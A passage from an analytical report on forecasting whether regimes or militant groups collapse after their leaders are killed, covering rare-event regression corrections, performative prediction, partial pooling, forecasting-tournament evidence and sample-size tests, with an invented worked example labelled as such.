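At a 2% base rate, an uncorrected estimate of 98% means that collapse is as likely as not. Omitting the correction inflates estimates much more than any of the counting errors above. The mistake is also easy to miss, because it doesn't affect the AUC. But the published state models don't appear to make it. For example, Beger and colleagues gave most of the 20 countries they considered most at risk in 2014 a probability of 3% or 4%.

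The correction requires a value for τ. King and Zeng point out that τ is easy to find for wars, because anyone can count them. Leadership strikes on states have no agreed rate. If τ could be between 5% and 20%, an uncorrected estimate of 80% falls to between 17% and 50%.

The formula also cannot correct for a badly chosen sample. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole population, because the patients also differ in their access to doctors and tests. A modeller would make the same mistake by taking collapses from famous manhunts and survivors from a list of every known militant group. Press coverage might then appear to predict collapse.

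When a data set has few collapses, ordinary logistic regression errs in the other direction and makes collapse look too unlikely. With only five collapses to learn from, a modeller will probably never see the kind that comes with little warning, so the model sets the bar for predicting collapse too high. For a simple model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng estimate the error in the constant as

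(π̄ − 0.5) / (n × π̄ × (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of cases and π̄ is the average chance of collapse. With 100 cases and an average chance of 2%, the error is about −0.24, which turns a true 2% into 1.6%. With 1,000 cases the model gives 1.95%, and the error hardly matters.

Allison (2012) explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that rare events are a problem for logistic regression only when the data contain few of them. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 safe, although the rate is 2% in both. Datasets of leadership strikes on states are much closer to the first example.

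King and Zeng identify another reason estimates come out too low. Researchers usually calculate a probability from their best estimate of each weight and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates. If the log of the odds has a standard error of 1, King and Zeng's approximation raises a 2% estimate to about 2.9%, an increase of nearly half but less than one percentage point.

### Targets and attackers both learn

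Future targets of leadership strikes are likely to differ from past ones, because they study earlier strikes. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, for example, reorganised its command after watching the United States invade two neighbouring countries. If potential targets now prepare better than past ones did, estimates based on past cases will overstate their fragility. No study in this report measures the size of that error. If a group had a 20% chance of ending within two years and preparation halved its yearly risk of ending, that chance would fall to about 10%.

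Attackers also learn, so the historical record can understate fragility. US forces can now plan strikes far faster than they could in 2003. Few past organisations had to replace their leaders under that kind of pressure, so their survival may be weak evidence that the next target will survive.

Outsiders can also overrate how well a target has adapted. Before bin Laden's death, many scholars thought decentralisation had made al-Qaeda more dangerous. According to Price, much of the evidence from his compound showed that he was still centralising power and helping to plan attacks. Forecasters who had counted on decentralisation to protect al-Qaeda were partly wrong about its structure, although the group survived him.

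### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can cause a distribution shift when the forecast, or someone's reaction to it, changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits the current mathematical framework to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone fits a model and uses it, which then changes the data.

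*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change how people behaved. Three scholars later replied that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple formulas for how this might work. Let p be the chance of collapse if nobody makes a forecast, and f the forecast. In the first formula, the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself:

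new chance = αf + (1 − α)p

where α is the strength of the pull. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling and a respected agency publishes a forecast of 50%. Some officers who read it decide to change sides. If α is 0.2, the regime's chance of falling rises to 18%. The forecast was still far too high, but it partly fulfilled itself.

In the second formula, a very confident forecast makes the outcome less certain:

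new chance = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

Suppose a regime has an 80% chance of falling and the agency publishes 95%. The regime arrests suspected plotters, its allies send money, and the chance drops to 56%. If the agency had published 73%, the forecast would have been right, because the chance of collapse would then also have been 73%. This example illustrates the reply to Morgenstern, although a real forecaster would rarely know how people would react.

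Nobody has measured either effect for leadership strikes, so neither the size nor the direction of this bias is known. But decisions based on private forecasts can create a bias with a clear direction. Suppose ten regimes each have a 15% chance of falling if someone kills their leader. A government's analysts put the chance at 25% for five of them and 5% for the other five, so their estimates are right on average. If the government attacks only when the estimate is above 20%, every forecast for a regime it attacks will be ten percentage points too high. The underestimates go untested because the government doesn't attack those regimes.

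Making a separate forecast for each possible action can keep a forecast from changing the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. The US National Intelligence Council did something similar before the Iran war when it considered a small campaign and a large one separately. The method fails if the target also reads the forecast and reacts to it, which is more likely with a public market than with a classified report.

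A well-calibrated forecast can also be useless. The 2025 paper on social events shows that forecasts which change outcomes can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the differences between cases. If a patron always sends its endangered allies just enough help to bring each one's risk of collapse down to 10%, a forecaster who gives every ally 10% will be perfectly calibrated but won't know which of them needs help.

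### Leaders without a record

Killing a leader can destroy some of the information that forecasters need. Pascal (2026) argues in *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction* that intelligence analysts spend years studying how foreign leaders make decisions. When a strike kills those leaders, power passes to people with no track record in their new positions. He suggests this may be one reason Iran's refusal to give in surprised American policymakers. President Trump said in March that it wasn't clear who controlled Iran, and presented this as a sign of weakness. Bucy likewise wrote in October that the Tehran the world knew had died with Khamenei.

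Pascal's argument is convincing about how a new leader will negotiate or retaliate, but it explains errors in forecasting collapse less well. He concedes that none of Iran's new leaders was completely unknown, and Mohsen Rezaei had been a public figure since the 1980s. The National Intelligence Council didn't need to know who the next leader would be to expect, correctly, that the regime would survive. Before the war, analysts had Khamenei's long record to study, yet Mossad's director still expected a revolt.

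Losing this information makes forecasts less accurate, but not necessarily too high or too low. Suppose that knowing the leaders would let a forecaster divide regimes into two equal groups, one with a 5% chance of collapse and the other with a 25% chance. Without that knowledge, the forecaster should give every regime a 15% chance. The average forecast is still right, and the average Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.1175 to 0.1275. The forecasts become biased only if the forecaster treats confusion about who is in charge as evidence that no one is in charge.

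### The net bias

The overall direction of the skew depends on counts that nobody has made. Price recorded 40 quick endings among 131 groups, or 31%. If ten of those were only pauses or changes of name, the true rate would be 23%. If the four-attack rule had also excluded 50 small groups that fell apart after losing their leaders, the true rate would be 44%.

The historical record probably understates the chance of collapse for a militant group in its first months, because many similar groups never entered the data. For an established organisation that has had years to prepare, it probably overstates that chance somewhat, since many past targets were weaker or less prepared. This second judgement deserves low confidence, because faster attacks or the loss of a foreign protector could easily outweigh the target's preparations.

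## How should collapse be forecast after a leadership strike?

A forecaster should define the outcome and the deadline, start from base rates, and adjust for what is known about the regime. In the invented case below, this gives a 15% chance of collapse within a year. Using other reference classes gives estimates from 4% to 48%.

### An invented regime

The base rates in this example come from the historical evidence on autocracies. Everything else is made up.

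On 1 March a foreign air strike kills the president of Valdonia, whose party has ruled for 25 years. The vice-president takes the oath two days later, as the constitution requires. A week after the strike, no army unit has changed sides. Rebels with several thousand fighters hold two towns in the north, and the attacker has no troops in the country.

The forecaster defines three outcomes for 1 March of the following year. Collapse means the ruling party's leadership group no longer decides who governs. Degradation means the regime survives, but for the previous three months it has not controlled one of its provincial capitals or has exported less than half as much oil as it used to. Continuity means neither has happened.

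Two reference classes seem relevant. After a natural death, 13% of autocracies fell by the following year. For assassinations there is only a rough estimate, which adds the 28 points implied by Jones and Olken's results to the 5% risk of an ordinary year, for a total of 33%. The forecaster gives natural deaths two-thirds of the weight because their rate is much better measured:

(2/3 × 13%) + (1/3 × 33%) ≈ 20%

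### Adjusting the odds

A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the share of collapsing regimes in which the evidence would appear, divided by the share of surviving regimes in which it would. All the shares here are illustrative guesses.

| Evidence | Seen in regimes that fall | Seen in regimes that survive | Multiplier | New odds | Chance of collapse |
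|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Successor takes over under the rules | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |
| No defections in the first week | 63% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.0875 | 8% |
| Armed rebels hold territory | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.175 | 15% |

Multiplying in this way assumes each piece of evidence adds new information. But generals are more likely to stay loyal when a successor takes over smoothly, so the first two multipliers partly count the same fact twice. If the army's loyalty added no information beyond the smooth succession, the forecaster should drop the 0.7, and the answer would return to 20%.

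The remaining 85% covers the two kinds of survival, degradation and continuity. If the forecaster thinks 60% of surviving regimes in this position would be degraded, the full forecast is 15% collapse, 51% degradation and 34% continuity. A planner who saw only the 15% might wrongly conclude that the strike would probably achieve little.

The three multipliers together come to 0.7. Applying that to other starting points shows how much depends on the reference class.

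| Reference class | Starting chance | After the same adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Any autocracy, ordinary year | 5% | 4% |
| Natural death | 13% | 9% |
| The blend used above | 20% | 15% |
| Assassination (rough estimate) | 33% | 26% |
| Any exit except natural death | 57% | 48% |

The last class, which includes coups and revolutions, is a poor match for Valdonia. Still, two careful forecasters could agree on every fact about the country while one defends 9% and the other 26%. They should publish the range as well as the single figure.

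### Borrowing strength from larger groups

The weights of two-thirds and one-third were a judgement. Partial pooling replaces that judgement with a rule. It pulls each group's collapse rate towards a common average, and pulls hardest on the groups with the fewest cases:

pooled rate = B × common average + (1 − B) × the group's own rate

B = s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own rate, which shrinks as cases accumulate, and τ measures how much the true rates differ between groups. If τ is zero, every group gets the same estimated rate, and as τ grows, each group's estimate moves closer to its own rate.

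Suppose a researcher had the following invented records and assumed that τ was eight percentage points.

| How the leader died | Regimes that collapsed | Own rate | B | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign air strike | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.85 | 27% |
| Assassination by a citizen | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0.53 | 26% |
| Natural death | 10 of 80 | 12.5% | 0.22 | 15% |

The common average is 22%. Air strikes supply only 11% of its weight, while natural deaths supply 56%. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) describes it as a general property of the method that groups of cases with weak data count for less in setting the common average, while their estimates move further towards it.

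Partial pooling suits leadership strikes because a rate based on four cases is nearly worthless alone, yet combining those cases with 100 others would hide any real difference. Small trials in rare diseases pose a similar problem, and *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) recommends the method as a safeguard against reading too much into extreme results. It can also predict better. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) held back about 20% of its records, and partial pooling predicted them better than treating all the colleges alike or modelling each one separately.

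The amount of borrowing depends heavily on the data. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) gave the common average only 2% to 7% of the weight at each site, compared with around 50% in an earlier study of microcredit. Three groups are too few to estimate τ well, so choosing it still takes some judgement, which partial pooling makes explicit. If the researcher above had assumed 20 points instead of eight, the pooled rate for air strikes would have been 39%.

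### What makes forecasters more accurate

The best evidence on forecasting practice comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. The tournament's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

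Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. The scores here are from the tournament's second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

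| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 |
| "Superforecasters" in elite teams | 0.19 |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, so their score reflects talent as well as teamwork. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% across all four years. That is a good result for an hour of training, but it can't all be attributed to base rates because the course taught several things at once.

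Forecasters seldom used statistics when explaining their forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score 55,463 explanations from the tournament. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% and statistical reasoning, which includes using base rates, in 19%. Forecasters who relied on the particulars of the case (the "inside view") tended to be less accurate. This is a correlation, and better forecasters may simply write different explanations.

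Forecasters who update often also tend to be more accurate. In Atanasov and colleagues' model, a typical untrained forecaster who made 1.7 forecasts per question scored 0.36, while one who made 2.8 scored a better 0.33. Forecasters who moved by 10 points at a time instead of 20 also scored 0.33. But deliberately making smaller changes wouldn't have helped. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every change 20% to 30% larger, accuracy improved by 0.3%. People who made small changes did better largely because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction.

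For Valdonia, a forecaster would mostly lower the forecast slowly. If the monthly risk is constant and nothing important happens, the 15% chance of collapse by the deadline should fall to about 14% after one month and 8% after six. A forecaster who still says 15% in September has in effect doubled the estimate of the monthly risk.

Combining many people's forecasts also helps, but it can't fix every kind of error. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separated errors that lean in one direction (bias) from random scatter (noise), and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise. The same researchers found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

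If forecasters overpredict collapse because of a shared bias, averaging their forecasts will not remove it. Suppose a thousand people all believe that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each will put the chance of two heads in a row at 36% instead of 25%, so the average of their forecasts will also be 36%.

More elaborate methods weight the better forecasters more heavily and then push the average away from 50%, because each person knows only part of what the group knows. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested one on 303 of the tournament's questions. It separated events that happened from events that didn't almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.985, and beat the machine-learning models he compared it with. Its final step is

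adjusted p = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

which turns an average forecast of 20% into 11% but leaves 51% almost unchanged. It would therefore have done nothing to correct Polymarket's price in early March. The exponent of 1.5 also comes from tournaments on general political questions, and nobody knows whether it suits leadership strikes.

### Testing for overprediction

Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance of collapse after each of a series of strikes, and the true rate is 10%. A formula from the US standards institute, in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, shows how many cases would probably expose the error:

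N ≥ ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the forecast rate and p₁ the true one. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level that looks only for overprediction, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Then

N ≥ ((1.645 × 0.458 + 0.842 × 0.3) / 0.2)² ≈ 25

A test for errors in both directions would need about 33 cases. NIST's correction for small samples adds five to either figure.

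With 25 cases, the forecasters fail the test if three or fewer regimes collapse. The chance of that is 3% if the 30% forecast is right, and 76% if the true rate is 10%. The 76% is slightly below 80% because the formula is an approximation.

Smaller errors are much harder to detect.

| Forecast | True rate | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25 |
| 30% | 20% | 119 |
| 15% | 10% | 282 |

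The claim about decentralised adversaries is even harder to test because it compares two groups. Suppose forecasters gave every organisation a 30% chance of collapse, and 20% of centralised and 10% of decentralised organisations collapsed. Under the equivalent formula for two groups, the test would need about 157 cases of each type.

Militant groups could supply enough cases for the simplest test. Price recorded 204 cases of a group losing its top leader between 1970 and 2008, or about five a year, so collecting 25 cases might take five years. Foreign powers kill heads of state so rarely that the same test could take generations.

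### Many forecasts, one war

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but forecasts about the same war usually aren't. Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026) reports two sets of Polymarket odds on the regime's fall. Between 28 February and early June, the odds of a fall in the short term dropped from 41% to 1%, and the odds of a fall by a later deadline dropped from 55% to 13%. Both dropped because the regime had survived those months, and both bets would have paid out if it had collapsed in March.

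In *Eight for Eight*, the political scientist Robert Pape (2026) counts eight forecasts he made about the Iran conflict from mid-2025 and reports that all eight came true. All eight come from one theory, in which each attack draws the attacker into a bigger one. If a single fact, such as Washington's willingness to escalate, decided most of them, getting all eight right might be little more surprising than getting one right. If the forecasts were instead independent and each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all eight coming true would be 1 in 256. Pape also chose which forecasts to count and judged the results himself.

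Statisticians adjust for such links by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per war and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same war. Suppose a researcher has 25 strikes, five from each of five wars, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the 25 strikes carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the test would need 75. Strikes on different organisations can be linked as well. Iran and Hezbollah, for example, fought the same enemy and shared money and weapons.

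### Is each case too singular?

Some critics would object that no base rate could apply to Iran in 2026, because no foreign air force had ever killed the leader of a revolutionary theocracy. This view has some scholarly support. Atanasov and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Koehler's argument that people are right to ignore base rates that are ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. The rates for leadership strikes fit that description fairly well. Atanasov and colleagues also consider the value of base rates in real-world forecasting an open question.

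A forecaster who rejects base rates still relies on past cases. Someone who argues that a regime will survive because its army is loyal is drawing on what happened elsewhere, without counting how often loyal armies failed to save a regime. Stating the reference class lets other people challenge it. A unique feature matters only if there is some reason to think it changes the risk, and the forecaster can then include it as a multiplier on the base rate.

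Strong evidence about the case can still outweigh the base rate. If the Valdonian army's main garrison joined the rebels and marched on the capital, a forecaster might judge such a defection 50 times as likely in a regime about to fall as in one that will survive. That would raise the probability of collapse from 15% to about 90%. The objection is strongest when there is no such evidence and the plausible reference classes disagree, as they did for Iran on 28 February. Base rates could then rule out near-certainty in either direction, but they couldn't show whether 5% or 30% was the better forecast.
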